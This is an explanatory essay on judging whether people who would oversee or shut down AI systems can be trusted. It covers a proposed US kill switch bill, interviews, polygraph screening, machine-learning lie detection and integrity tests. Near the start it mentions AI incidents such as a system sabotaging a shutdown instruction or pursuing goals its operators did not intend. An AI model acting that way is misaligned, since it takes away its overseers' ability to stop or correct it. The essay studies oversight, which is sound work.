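# Knowing people's motives well enough to trust them with power

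## What would it mean to know someone's motives well enough?

Societies decide whom to trust with power partly by vetting candidates and partly by writing rules that limit what an office-holder can do alone. Vetting means collecting and judging evidence about a person before, and sometimes after, giving them access or authority. Banks, intelligence services and nuclear forces all do it. Vetting now matters for artificial intelligence too, because plans for keeping a powerful AI system under human control rely on an overseer, a person with authority to approve, correct or stop the system. The plans assume that the overseer's motives are good, or at least that someone can find out whether they are.

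A bill in the United States Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), shows what such a post could look like. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, 2026 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI company to shut a system down after a serious incident, such as the system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or causing unintended damage of $100 million or more. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need the consent of either. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. Its request would go to the same Secretary, would not suspend the order, and would fail if the Secretary did not respond within five days. A federal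 appeals court could review the matter afterwards. According to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, the bill was still in committee in mid-September.

Congress would need to know whether the Secretary is corrupt and whether they would order a shutdown when one was needed. A corrupt Secretary could shut down the competitor of a favoured company, or let a dangerous system keep running, since the bill allows a shutdown order but never requires one. Even an honest Secretary would be tempted not to act. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that the incentives work against using a kill switch even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown harms competitiveness and disrupts operations.

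Other people matter besides the Secretary. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses the term "intervention owners" for whoever has technical control of a switch and can carry out the order, which may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The machinery can be fast, but someone still has to decide to use it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts the output of the company's research models within 35 seconds of that decision.

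Engineers use the term human-in-the-loop oversight for designs in which a person must approve an AI system's important actions or can stop them. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes a common version, in which high-risk actions may wait for explicit human authorization while lower-risk ones run with less supervision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as monitoring and intervening, and count the overseer's motivation among the things that make it work. They also warn that a badly designed scheme creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) gives motives a more central role, treating oversight as more than procedural checkpoints and as dependent on motives.

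Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend or, in a broader usage, making it pursue good aims. The kill switch bill describes a failure of alignment in the narrow sense when it defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one where a system, outside testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A system that faithfully does what its operator wants is aligned in the narrow sense even if the operator wants a coup. Progress on narrow alignment therefore makes it more important to choose an operator of good character.

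### What "trustworthy" runs together

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives a minimal account on which a trustworthy person is competent and willing to do what others trust them to do. For someone who will hold an office for years, under pressure, "willing" is too broad. It combines present motives (what the person wants now, including what they want the office for), the stability of those motives over time, and resistance to pressure and temptation. Competence is a fourth component, and a person can have any three of the four and still fail badly. A sincere public servant may become a partisan in the sixth year. Another may keep every conviction but give in when someone threatens their children. An honest, steady, brave Secretary may misread a monitoring report and, without betraying anybody, leave the dangerous system running.

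Some of these components are much easier to find evidence for than others. Competence is the easiest to check, and it is what people usually check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the overseer's role typically goes to domain experts or to people trained to detect AI failures. Doubts about competence are also easier to contain. D'Cruz (2020), a philosopher who studies distrust, observes that they may stay within one area of expertise, so that someone can distrust a surgeon's investment advice and still accept the surgery. Doubts about whether someone means well are harder to confine. Resistance to temptation is probably the hardest component to check, because it can be observed only when someone is tempted. Most people have never been offered ten million dollars to ignore wrongdoing, so nobody, including them, has seen what they would do.

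*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list, holding that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power comes mostly with the office. Epistemic access is roughly the ability to know what the system is doing, which overlaps with competence. Self-control is close to resistance, and fitting intentions are present motives that suit the role. The list does not include stability separately, perhaps because it describes an overseer at a given moment, but anyone making an appointment has to consider the whole term.

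On what philosophers call risk-assessment views, it does not matter why a person behaves well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates these views with Russell Hardin and Diego Gambetta, and describes them as concerned only with how probable it is that the motivation will "exist or endure". Critics reply that this describes mere reliability. They give the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff decently only to keep them around to fantasise about. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

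The risk-assessment question is the right one to ask when giving people power, but answering it requires considering their reasons for behaving well. In Hardin's own account, a trustworthy person serves others' interests because they want the relationship to continue. That motive works well between a shopkeeper and a regular customer, but much less well for someone whose new powers mean they no longer need anybody's goodwill. Good conduct that rests on fear of being caught has the same weakness. Two candidates with identical records can therefore pose very different risks once in office because their reasons for behaving well differ.

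### How trust fails

Trust in an officeholder fails either because the wrong person got the job or because the right person got it and then changed or gave in to temptation.

Most screening tools guard against choosing the wrong person. Employers use questionnaires called integrity tests to predict theft, rule-breaking and other counterproductive work behaviour, the psychologists' term for conduct that harms an employer or colleagues. Psychologists judge a selection test by its validity, the correlation between test scores and later conduct, which runs from 0 (no use) to 1 (perfect prediction). Other screens look for the dark traits, as personality psychologists measure them: narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), Machiavellianism (cold manipulation of others), psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness) and sadism (enjoyment of others' pain).

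A test on the day of appointment cannot detect later changes. Governments deal with this partly through continuous vetting, which replaces a review every few years with automated record checks on people who hold a security clearance (official permission to handle secrets).

If powerful people behave worse than others, it is often hard to tell afterwards whether power changed them or worse people sought and won it. The selection effect is the difference between people who reach power and people who do not, before power has acted on them. Better screening helps with the selection effect but does little about the changes that power itself causes.

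### How small the risk has to be

Nobody can be certain of another person's motives, so "well enough" has to mean a probability low enough for the stakes. Let p be the probability that a candidate will betray the trust at some point. Good conduct brings a benefit B, betrayal brings a loss L, and leaving the post empty brings nothing. The expected value of appointing the candidate is

(1 − p) × B − p × L

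and this is above zero only when

p < B / (B + L).

If the harm from betrayal would equal the benefit from good conduct, the limit on the probability of betrayal is 50%. If the harm would be a thousand times the benefit, the limit is 1/1001, or about 0.1%. If it would be a million times the benefit, the limit is about one in a million.

The formula is crude in three important ways. Leaving a post empty may be dangerous if it means that nobody can stop the system, in which case the harm avoided by filling the post counts towards B and raises the limit. If a second candidate is available, showing that the first is better than an empty post is not enough to justify choosing them. For the gravest powers, L is a guess, so the limit is too. Still, for an office whose holder could cause a catastrophe, it is hard to find plausible values that put the acceptable risk anywhere near what people accept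 in ordinary hiring.

The probability p also covers the whole time in office. To keep the total risk under 0.1% over ten years, the risk each year must stay under about 0.01%. A flawless test before someone takes office would not meet that requirement, since all the remaining risk would come from later change and temptation.

### What a test result is worth

Four quantities determine how far a test moves the probability. The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait, or will commit the act, being screened for. Sensitivity is the share of truly untrustworthy people whom the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of trustworthy people whom it wrongly flags. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a result changes the odds that a person is untrustworthy. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

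odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

The base rate gives the odds before the test. For example, a base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. When the test flags someone, the likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. When someone passes, it is (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false positive rate).

Suppose a shop hiring a cashier uses a test that flags 80% of applicants who would steal and 10% of those who wouldn't. A flag multiplies the odds that an applicant would steal by 8, and a pass multiplies them by about 0.22. Suppose also that 30% of applicants would steal, and that a thief costs the shop four times what an honest cashier brings in. Hiring is then worthwhile only if the probability that the applicant would steal is below 20%. For an applicant who passes, it is about 8.7%, so the shop should hire them.

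The same result from the same pool would be far from good enough for an office where betrayal does a thousand times as much harm as loyal service does good, since 8.7% is 87 times the limit. But candidates for high office may be more trustworthy than this pool, so suppose that only 1% of them would betray the trust, and that 10,000 of them take the test.

| | Would betray | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
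| Test flags them | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| They pass | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |

Of those who pass, 20 in 8,930 would betray the trust, or 0.22%, which is more than twice the limit. The test would need a sensitivity of about 91% to get under the limit with the same false positive rate, or about 99.99% if L were a million times B.

In the top row, the test catches 80% of the untrustworthy, yet only 7.5% of the people it flags are untrustworthy. Confusing these two numbers amounts to ignoring the base rate. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen noticed their colleagues making this mistake in 1955. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955), Meehl and Rosen complained that published work on psychological tests almost never reported base rates, so readers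 could not tell whether a test led to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would.

In the example it does not. It makes no sense to count errors equally when one kind is a thousand times worse than the other. Approving all 10,000 candidates untested would be right 99% of the time, and following the test would be right 90% of the time. But approving everyone loses 90,100B, while approving only those who pass loses 11,090B. The test greatly reduces the loss, but appointing nobody is still better because it loses nothing.

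Adding a second test of the same quality would bring the risk down to about 0.05%, which is inside the limit, if its errors were independent of the first test's. That independence is hard to achieve, because someone who can hide an ambition from one interviewer can probably hide it from the next, in which case the second test adds little. A stricter pass mark also helps by raising sensitivity, but it turns away more trustworthy people. That may be acceptable for a single post with many able candidates, at least until it starts to exclude the most competent.

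Checking that any of these numbers are true is harder. To show with 95% confidence that a method of choosing people keeps the betrayal rate below 0.1%, one would need to follow about 3,000 people chosen that way and find no betrayals. A shop chain can collect that many records on its cashiers, but a newly created office has had no holders, and each candidate for it has only one life history to examine, most of it spent without much power.

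That shortage of trials is one reason an emulation, a software copy of a particular person's brain that would think and act as that person does, would be interesting. In principle, an examiner could put it through the same temptation thousands of times. No such emulation exists yet. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes the goal as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, and reports that no method has yet recorded the individual signals of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In September 2026, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games, using a newly released wiring map of the male fruit fly's nervous system. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) wrote that "we have not uploaded flies" and found that most of the demonstrations with available code did not run the full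 loop from sensation to movement.

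## Can interviews or polygraphs uncover hidden motives?

The simplest way to find out what a candidate wants from an office is to ask. Someone who wants it for bad reasons will probably lie, so the answer's usefulness depends on how well the interviewer can recognise a lie.

Most people have very little ability to detect lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. Typically, half of the statements were true, and the judges had to classify each one on the spot, with no equipment, training or chance to check anything. They were right about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and recognised 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies.

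Suppose that every untrustworthy candidate lies in an interview and every trustworthy one tells the truth. An interviewer who performs like these judges would disbelieve 47% of the untrustworthy candidates and 39% of the trustworthy ones. The odds that a candidate is untrustworthy would therefore be about 13% lower if the interviewer believed them. If 1% of all candidates would betray the trust, so would about 0.87% of those the interviewer believes.

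Professional experience does not seem to help people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which experts (including police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors) and non-experts judged the same statements. On average the experts did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Familiarity with the speaker helps a little. Judges who had already seen a speaker were right about 56% of the time, against 52% for judges who had not, though familiarity also made them more likely to believe the speaker.

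People with a strong motive to be convincing also look less honest, whether or not they are lying. Judges who watched silent videos of speakers believed 54% of those with little at stake and 47% of those with more. Every candidate for a powerful office has a lot at stake, so an interviewer who trusts appearances may end up appointing calm candidates over nervous ones.

Critics of this research complain that laboratory lies are trivial. Bond and DePaulo reply that the studies include murderers' lies and deceit in criminal interrogations, and that judges' accuracy hardly changes. They do concede that experiments stop judges from gathering evidence. When asked how they discovered a real lie, people rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually say that the discovery took days, weeks or months and came from physical evidence or somebody else.

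### Asking for facts that someone can check

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, builds on that point by noting that in most experiments the judge watches passively for signs of lying, whereas a real investigator can ask questions. *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) tested how much difference asking questions makes. Students played a quiz for cash, each with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers, and could look at the answers while the researcher was out of the room. An expert interrogator then interviewed each student for about four minutes, asking how the student had known the right answers, how someone might cheat, and what the partner would say in the next interview (Jarrett, 2014, *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*).

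The interrogator classified all 33 students correctly, but only four had cheated, so calling everybody honest would have scored 88%. A second experiment was a harder test because cheating was more common. Five federal agents interviewed 89 students, and 40 of the games had involved cheating. The agents were right about whether cheating had occurred 97.8% of the time. Other students who watched a sample of the interviews on tape were right 93.6% of the time, which suggests that the skill lies mostly in asking the right questions rather than in interpreting the answers.

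Confessions account for much of this success. All four cheaters in the first experiment confessed, and the agents in the second obtained confessions in 34 of the 40 cases, none of them false. But the interrogators knew which act to ask about, it had just happened, and the students had little to lose by admitting it. A candidate who plans to misuse an office has not done anything yet and would lose the office by confessing.

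Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, advises interviewers to ignore demeanour because many people's manner does not match their state of mind. An honest autistic person can seem deceptive, and a friendly, confident extrovert can be lying. Levine recommends investigating first, then asking for details that someone can check, and revising the verdict as evidence comes in. Levine (2014), in *Active Deception Detection*, notes that most studies find accuracy only slightly above chance even when the person judging honesty takes an active part, but that checking facts, prompting revealing answers and encouraging honest admissions help.

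This advice means a vetting interviewer should replace questions like "Would you use this office to help your friends?", which give an investigator nothing to check, with questions like "Which of your friends won contracts from your last department?" An investigator can check the answer to that, and a false one could be discovered years later. But the answer would describe only conduct, and the investigator would still have to infer the motive behind it.

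### Sincere answers can be wrong

An interviewer who caught every lie would still learn only what candidates believe about themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one study, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and they preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their own behaviour often just give a plausible theory of why anyone would behave that way.

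In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters sometimes handed them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Many participants did not notice the switch and gave reasons anyway. The researchers found very few differences between the wording of these explanations and that of genuine ones, so an interviewer would have had little basis for telling them apart.

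The meaning of the stocking result is still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the sceptical readings mistake what the shoppers were supposed to be introspecting about. The dispute matters for vetting because a shopper can know which pair of stockings she preferred without knowing why. Candidates likewise probably know that they want an office, and may know that they want the salary or the status. They are more likely to be wrong about how much each of these counts, and about what they would do if their reasons conflicted. Someone who sincerely believes that they are seeking power for the public good may not discover otherwise until the public good requires them to give up that power.

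Friends can correct some of these mistakes. Simine Vazire, a psychologist, compared people's ratings of their own personalities with other people's ratings of them. She gave 165 volunteers a range of tasks to see who was right, according to the university's account, *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010). In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Vazire proposed that people judge their own traits better when those traits are hard for others to observe, such as a tendency to worry, while others judge better when a trait is highly evaluative, meaning plainly good or bad to have. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, she writes that friends probably know better than we do whether we are selfish or callous.

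Neither candidates nor their friends are ideal judges of the motives that matter most in an overseer, such as greed or a wish to dominate. These motives are hard for others to see, which favours the candidate's own account, but they are also unflattering, which favours the friends' account. The friends' advantage in judging unflattering motives is still a good reason to interview former colleagues and subordinates. They should be chosen without the candidate's help, since a candidate will tend to suggest people who think well of them.

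### How a polygraph test works

A polygraph records several bodily functions at once. The usual sensors are rubber tubes over the chest and abdomen for breathing, metal plates on the fingers for sweating, and a cuff for heart rate and blood pressure (Cumming, 2007, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*).

A polygraph examiner first goes over the questions with the person, then attaches the sensors and asks for yes-or-no answers. Some questions concern the matter under investigation, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" The most common format also includes comparison questions about vaguer misdeeds that make most people uneasy, such as "Have you ever lied to someone who trusted you?" The examiner then compares the reactions on the chart. In theory, a guilty person will react more strongly to the questions about the file, and an innocent person to the comparison questions.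 If the chart suggests deception, the examiner usually questions the person further.

A polygraph chart shows how strongly the body reacted, and bodies react for many reasons. The fullest review of the evidence is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), written by a committee of scientists for the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. The review points out that the fear of seeming guilty can produce the same responses as guilt. There is some evidence that this happens to truthful people who belong to stigmatised groups or whom the examiner already suspects.

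The polygraph still has some value in investigating a known event. The committee drew on 57 studies, nearly all of modest quality, and concluded that such tests distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection" when the people tested aren't trained to beat them. It also thought that the tests are less accurate in practice than the studies suggest. All 57 studies concerned a specific incident, usually a mock crime.

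Polygraph screening is harder than investigating a specific incident because the examiner has no known event to ask about. If a file is missing, the person being tested knows whether they took it. A screening examiner has to ask something like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" Two employees who each once mentioned a project to a spouse may both answer "no", but one may feel calm and the other guilty. The National Research Council observed that examiners often cannot establish the true answer even afterwards, which makes it difficult to measure how accurate screening is.

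Testing job applicants raises another problem because the employer wants to know what they will do in the future. An agency may ask about past drug use when its concern is future spying, and the committee found no explicit, plausible theory connecting the two. An applicant who does not yet intend to betray an employer can truthfully deny any such intention.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A National Research Council committee worked through an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The committee thought real screening would probably be less accurate. The examiner still has to decide how suspicious a chart must look before the person fails, so the committee showed the results for two cutoffs.

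| | Strict cutoff | Lenient cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

The strict cutoff catches most of the spies, but about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who does, leaving investigators with 1,606 people to look into. The lenient cutoff reduces that number to 41 because nearly all the loyal employees pass, but so do eight of the ten spies. With either cutoff, investigators couldn't tell from the test results which of the people who failed were spies.

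The bottom two rows matter more to someone deciding whether to trust a person who has passed. Before the test, the odds that a given employee is a spy are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. Passing at the strict cutoff lowers the odds to 2 to 8,392, or 1 to 4,196, a factor of 4.2. Passing at the lenient cutoff lowers them to 8 to 9,951, or about 1 to 1,244. That is a factor of only 1.25, which is not much better than an interviewer's hunch.

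Even these modest reductions leave a small probability of spying, about 0.02% at the strict cutoff, but that is mostly because spying is rare to begin with and only slightly because of the test. If 1% of the candidates for some office would betray it, and the test worked equally well on them, a strict pass would lower the risk to about 0.24%, still more than twice the 0.1% limit in the earlier example of a high office. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes that the polygraph can detect a future betrayal as easily as a present one.

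A failed polygraph can be much stronger evidence of guilt in a criminal investigation than in employee screening. The National Research Council also imagined 10,000 suspects, half of them guilty. With the same accuracy and cutoffs, between 83% and 98% of the suspects who failed would be guilty, compared with between 0.5% and 5% of the employees who failed. A detective and a security officer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how far to trust a failed test, both with good reason.

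Agencies seem to prefer lenient cutoffs. The committee inferred this from the very small proportion of people who failed screening tests at the Department of Energy, the Department of Defense and the FBI. It concluded that such programmes must miss most of the deceptive people they test, so passing one is weak evidence of loyalty.

Supporters of the polygraph dispute these estimates and, according to Cumming, put its accuracy at 80% to 90%. If the test correctly classified 90% of spies and 90% of loyal employees, it would catch nine of the ten spies among the same 10,000 people and fail 999 loyal employees. A pass would lower the odds that someone was a spy ninefold. That would make the test useful, but more than 99% of the people who failed it would be loyal.

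### Admissions, deterrence and three spies

The better defence of the polygraph is that it can be useful even if it is inaccurate. People who are about to take the test, or have just failed it, sometimes admit to things that no background check had found. Others may not apply for a sensitive job, or may decide not to pass on a secret, because they expect a test. The National Research Council accepted that screening probably has some value in these ways.

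These benefits come from people's belief in the machine. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when attached to a polygraph than when attached to an inert device they believe is one. This hardly matters to an agency that wants admissions, since a confession that investigators can confirm is valuable however they obtained it. Deterrence is less dependable because it works worst on people who know the research, who may include the officials who run or depend on the system.

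A failed test can also lead investigators to better evidence. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who had been selling secrets to Russia since 1994, failed a routine polygraph examination in late 1995. The result prompted an investigation, which found that unexplained deposits in his bank accounts followed his trips abroad. The FBI arrested him in November 1996. The committee later recommended that agencies, if they use the polygraph for screening at all, treat a failure as a reason to start a detailed inquiry and not as conclusive by itself.

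Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes both passed polygraph examinations while spying. Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed examinations in 1986 and 1991, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba from 1985 until her arrest in 2001 and passed an examination in 1994. Their cases also show why the timing of a test matters. Even a perfect lie detector would have cleared Ames when he joined the CIA, because he worked there for more than twenty years before he started spying. Montes had agreed to help Cuba before she joined her agency, so a perfect detector could have caught her during hiring.

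Three cases cannot establish how often the polygraph catches spies. Nobody can count the spies who passed and were never discovered, or the people whom the test deterred from spying. But Ames and Montes show that someone can pass while engaged in serious and continuing betrayal. The committee's greatest worry was that officials would forget this and relax other precautions because everyone had passed.

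The Department of Energy eventually took much of the committee's advice. According to Cumming, it began screening employees by polygraph in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets. Congress then expanded the programme. In October 2006 the department stopped testing applicants and employees without a specific cause, such as signs of an undisclosed relationship with a foreign power. Selection for a random counterintelligence evaluation also counts as a cause. The number of people subject to testing fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. The new policy also barred the department from denying anyone access to secrets solely because of a polygraph result.

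The intelligence agencies defended polygraph screening, and applicants to the CIA and the National Security Agency still have to take a polygraph examination. A 1988 American law generally bars private employers from screening applicants this way, with exceptions for some government contractors, but it exempts the government as an employer. An AI company therefore usually could not test the engineers who control a shutdown switch, while a government department could test its own officials.

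### Lie detection by machine learning

A computer trained on thousands of examples might spot the signs of lying even if people cannot. Researchers usually label statements as true or false, train a program to find the patterns that go with each label, and then test it on statements that were not used in training. To be useful for vetting, the program must still work when the people, the subject and the setting are all new.

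*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect lies from words alone. It pooled the results of 3,653 programs and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies. That is far better than unaided human judgement and about the same as the best manual methods, in which trained people score a statement for features such as its level of detail. If the programs misjudge liars and truth-tellers equally often, being judged truthful divides the odds that someone is lying by about 2.9.

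This estimate probably overstates the programs' accuracy. Researchers had tested only 24% of the programs on independent data, where accuracy was up to 4.7 percentage points lower. Accuracy can fall further when the subject changes more. Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which programs trained to recognise false opinions did no better than chance on false statements of intention, the kind of lie that matters most in vetting.

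The training examples may explain part of this. About 42% of the studies used fake reviews. In the most popular collection, the genuine reviews came from a travel website and the fake ones were written by people who were paid. A program can score well by learning to tell the two sources apart, without learning anything about lying. The programs also do poorly when one category is much more common than the other. When 90% of the statements belonged to one category, they averaged 83.6% accuracy, while always choosing that category would have scored 90%.

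Large language models, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, did slightly worse than older statistical methods, perhaps because researchers mostly gave them instructions without training them for the task. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so the comparison leaves out the much stronger models that companies have released since.

Programs that also analyse faces and voices do worse in unfamiliar settings. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepGPT*, tested one on three standard collections of video clips. When they trained and tested it on clips from the same collection, its accuracy ranged from 61% to 73%. When they trained it on two collections and tested it on the third, its accuracy averaged 60.1%, compared with about 53.5% for two earlier systems. Another program, described in *DeceptionX* (2026), reached 70.1% on a collection of game-show clips but averaged 57.0%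 across collections not used in its training. If a program is 60% accurate for both liars and truth-tellers, a pass lowers the odds that someone is lying by a factor of 1.5.

Accuracy also falls when a lie-detection program is tested on people from a different country than the one it was trained on. Huang and colleagues collected 1,695 clips from American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of *To Tell the Truth*, a television show in which three contestants claim the same identity and two of them are lying. Their program averaged 62.6% accuracy when it trained and tested on clips from the same country, and 57.7% when the countries differed. Because two-thirds of the contestants in the clips are lying, calling everyone a liar would have scored about 67%.

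To detect bad motives, a program would have to learn from recordings of people explaining what they meant to do with power, each reliably labeled with what they really intended. Researchers struggle to get reliable labels even for simple lies. Loconte and colleagues found that only 12% of studies used statements whose truth anyone could fully verify. Labels for motives would have to come from what the speakers did years later, once they had power, and many of those with bad intentions would never get the chance to act on them.

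## Do past conduct and integrity tests predict honesty?

What candidates say about their motives is weak evidence, so an employer may prefer to look at what they have done. But past conduct predicts honesty only if honesty is a fairly stable trait, so that a person who is honest about expenses will also be honest about public contracts.

*Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, a set of slides by Sackett, a psychologist who studies hiring, lists five places an extra $20 could come from: a friend's wallet, an employer's cash drawer, a faulty cash machine, a shop assistant who gives too much change, or a wallet lying in the street. Plenty of people who would never take the money from a friend's wallet would keep the extra change.

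### Is honesty one trait or many?

In the 1920s, a team led by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody would find out. For example, children could improve their answers while marking their own tests, or keep coins that came with a puzzle. The team's *Studies in the nature of character* (1928) reported that few children were consistently honest or consistently dishonest. The correlation between a child's behaviour in one situation and another averaged only about 0.2, so knowing that a child had cheated on a test did little to help predict whether that child would take a coin. The researchers concluded that honesty is mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations.

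The psychologist Walter Mischel extended this doubt to personality in general in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. He pointed out that scores on personality questionnaires rarely correlate above about 0.3 with what people do in a particular situation. The view that situations explain behaviour better than traits became known as situationism.

The philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman later used situationism against the ancient idea of good character. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, describes an experiment in which people left a phone booth just as somebody dropped a folder of papers in front of them. Fourteen of the 16 people who had found a dime in the coin slot stopped to help, compared with one of the 25 who had found nothing. Doris concludes from experiments like this that differences in behaviour owe more to people's situations than to their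 personalities, that a person who seems honest or kind will often stop behaving that way when the situation changes, and that good and bad dispositions commonly coexist in the same person. He accepts that people have "local" traits, such as honesty with money at work, which can last for years. Harman went further and suggested that there may be no such thing as character.

Later work has weakened some of this evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) reports that the dime experiment had replication problems, although many other studies find that mood affects helping. Laboratory studies in which bystanders ignore an emergency may also exaggerate how passive people are. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries. But an average of 16 bystanders were present and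 fewer than four intervened, so most individuals still did nothing.

Mischel complained that readers had misunderstood his book to mean that people show no consistency. He later looked for consistency in how a person responds to particular kinds of situation. At a summer camp, for example, one child might become aggressive when other children teased him and another might not, and these patterns were fairly stable.

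Many defenders of traditional virtue reply instead that virtue was always supposed to be rare. Aristotle thought that most people behave well out of fear of punishment. Doris agrees that the experiments leave room for a few virtuous people. Anyone filling a single powerful post needs only one such person, but knowing that a few exist does not help them recognise one among candidates who have all behaved well so far.

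### Averages are predictable, single acts are not

The psychologist Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that the correlations were low because researchers had been comparing single acts. He had people record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. One day was a poor guide to another, but a person's average over many days was close to their average over many others. William Fleeson found much the same in 2001 by asking people several times a day how they had been behaving. Each person varied widely from hour to hour, but their averages hardly changed from one week to the next.

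A standard formula shows how Epstein and the situationists can both be right. Let r be the correlation between any two single acts. The average of n past acts then has a correlation of

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

with the average of n future acts, and a correlation of

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

with one future act. If r is 0.2, roughly what Hartshorne and May found, the formulas give these results.

| Past acts observed | Correlation with the average of as many future acts | Correlation with one future act |
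|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

With enough observations, we can predict someone's average future behaviour almost perfectly, but not their next act. However long the record, its correlation with a single future act can't exceed the square root of r, the average correlation between single acts. Here that limit is about 0.45.

A shop that hires a cashier cares about average conduct, because the cashier will handle money thousands of times. A government that appoints someone to control an emergency power may care mostly about one decision, which might come once in ten years or never. Even 0.45 is probably too optimistic for that decision, because the formula assumes that the new act resembles the old ones as much as they resemble each other. Doris uses the example of Jim, whom everyone considers brave but whom nobody has seen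 on a sinking ship. People who expect Jim to do his duty there are inferring his bravery from how he behaves in much safer situations.

Doris thinks the safest prediction is often that a person will do what most others would in the same situation. For vetting, this means starting with the base rate among people who have faced a similar choice. If most officials in such a post have given in to a certain pressure, a candidate's good reputation should only slightly lower the expectation that they will too.

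Some parts of a person's past are still much more informative than others. In *Character and Consistency*, Doris argues that good conduct is poor evidence of a trait when almost everyone behaves well in the same situation, and more useful evidence when the situation made good conduct difficult. Suppose that 95% of trustworthy candidates and 90% of untrustworthy ones have no record of dishonesty. A clean record then lowers the odds that a candidate is untrustworthy by only about 5%. Suppose also that some candidates once had to choose between reporting a powerful colleague and protecting their own career, and that 50% of the trustworthy ones and 20% of the untrustworthy ones reported the colleague. Learning that a candidate did so would lower the odds by 60%.

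Background investigators cannot create such a choice for a candidate who has never faced one, but Mischel's work suggests they can find more relevant cases by looking for situations that would have felt similar to the candidate, even if they look different on paper. Someone who drove critics out of a small charity may do the same in a government department, even though far more is at stake there.

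### What is in an integrity test

Employers rarely have detailed records of applicants' past temptations, so many use integrity tests instead. According to Sackett, the first ones came out of the polygraph industry in the 1960s and 1970s. Most tests now in use are of two types.

An overt integrity test consists of direct questions about dishonesty, such as how common the applicant thinks theft is, how severely employers should punish it, how easy it would be, and whether it is sometimes excusable. A typical item might be "Should a company dismiss a good employee who once took $5 from the till?" or "What share of employees steal from their employer?" Some tests also include questions about the applicant's own past thefts. The assumption is that people who steal tend to see theft as normal, and so give lenient answers without realising what these reveal.

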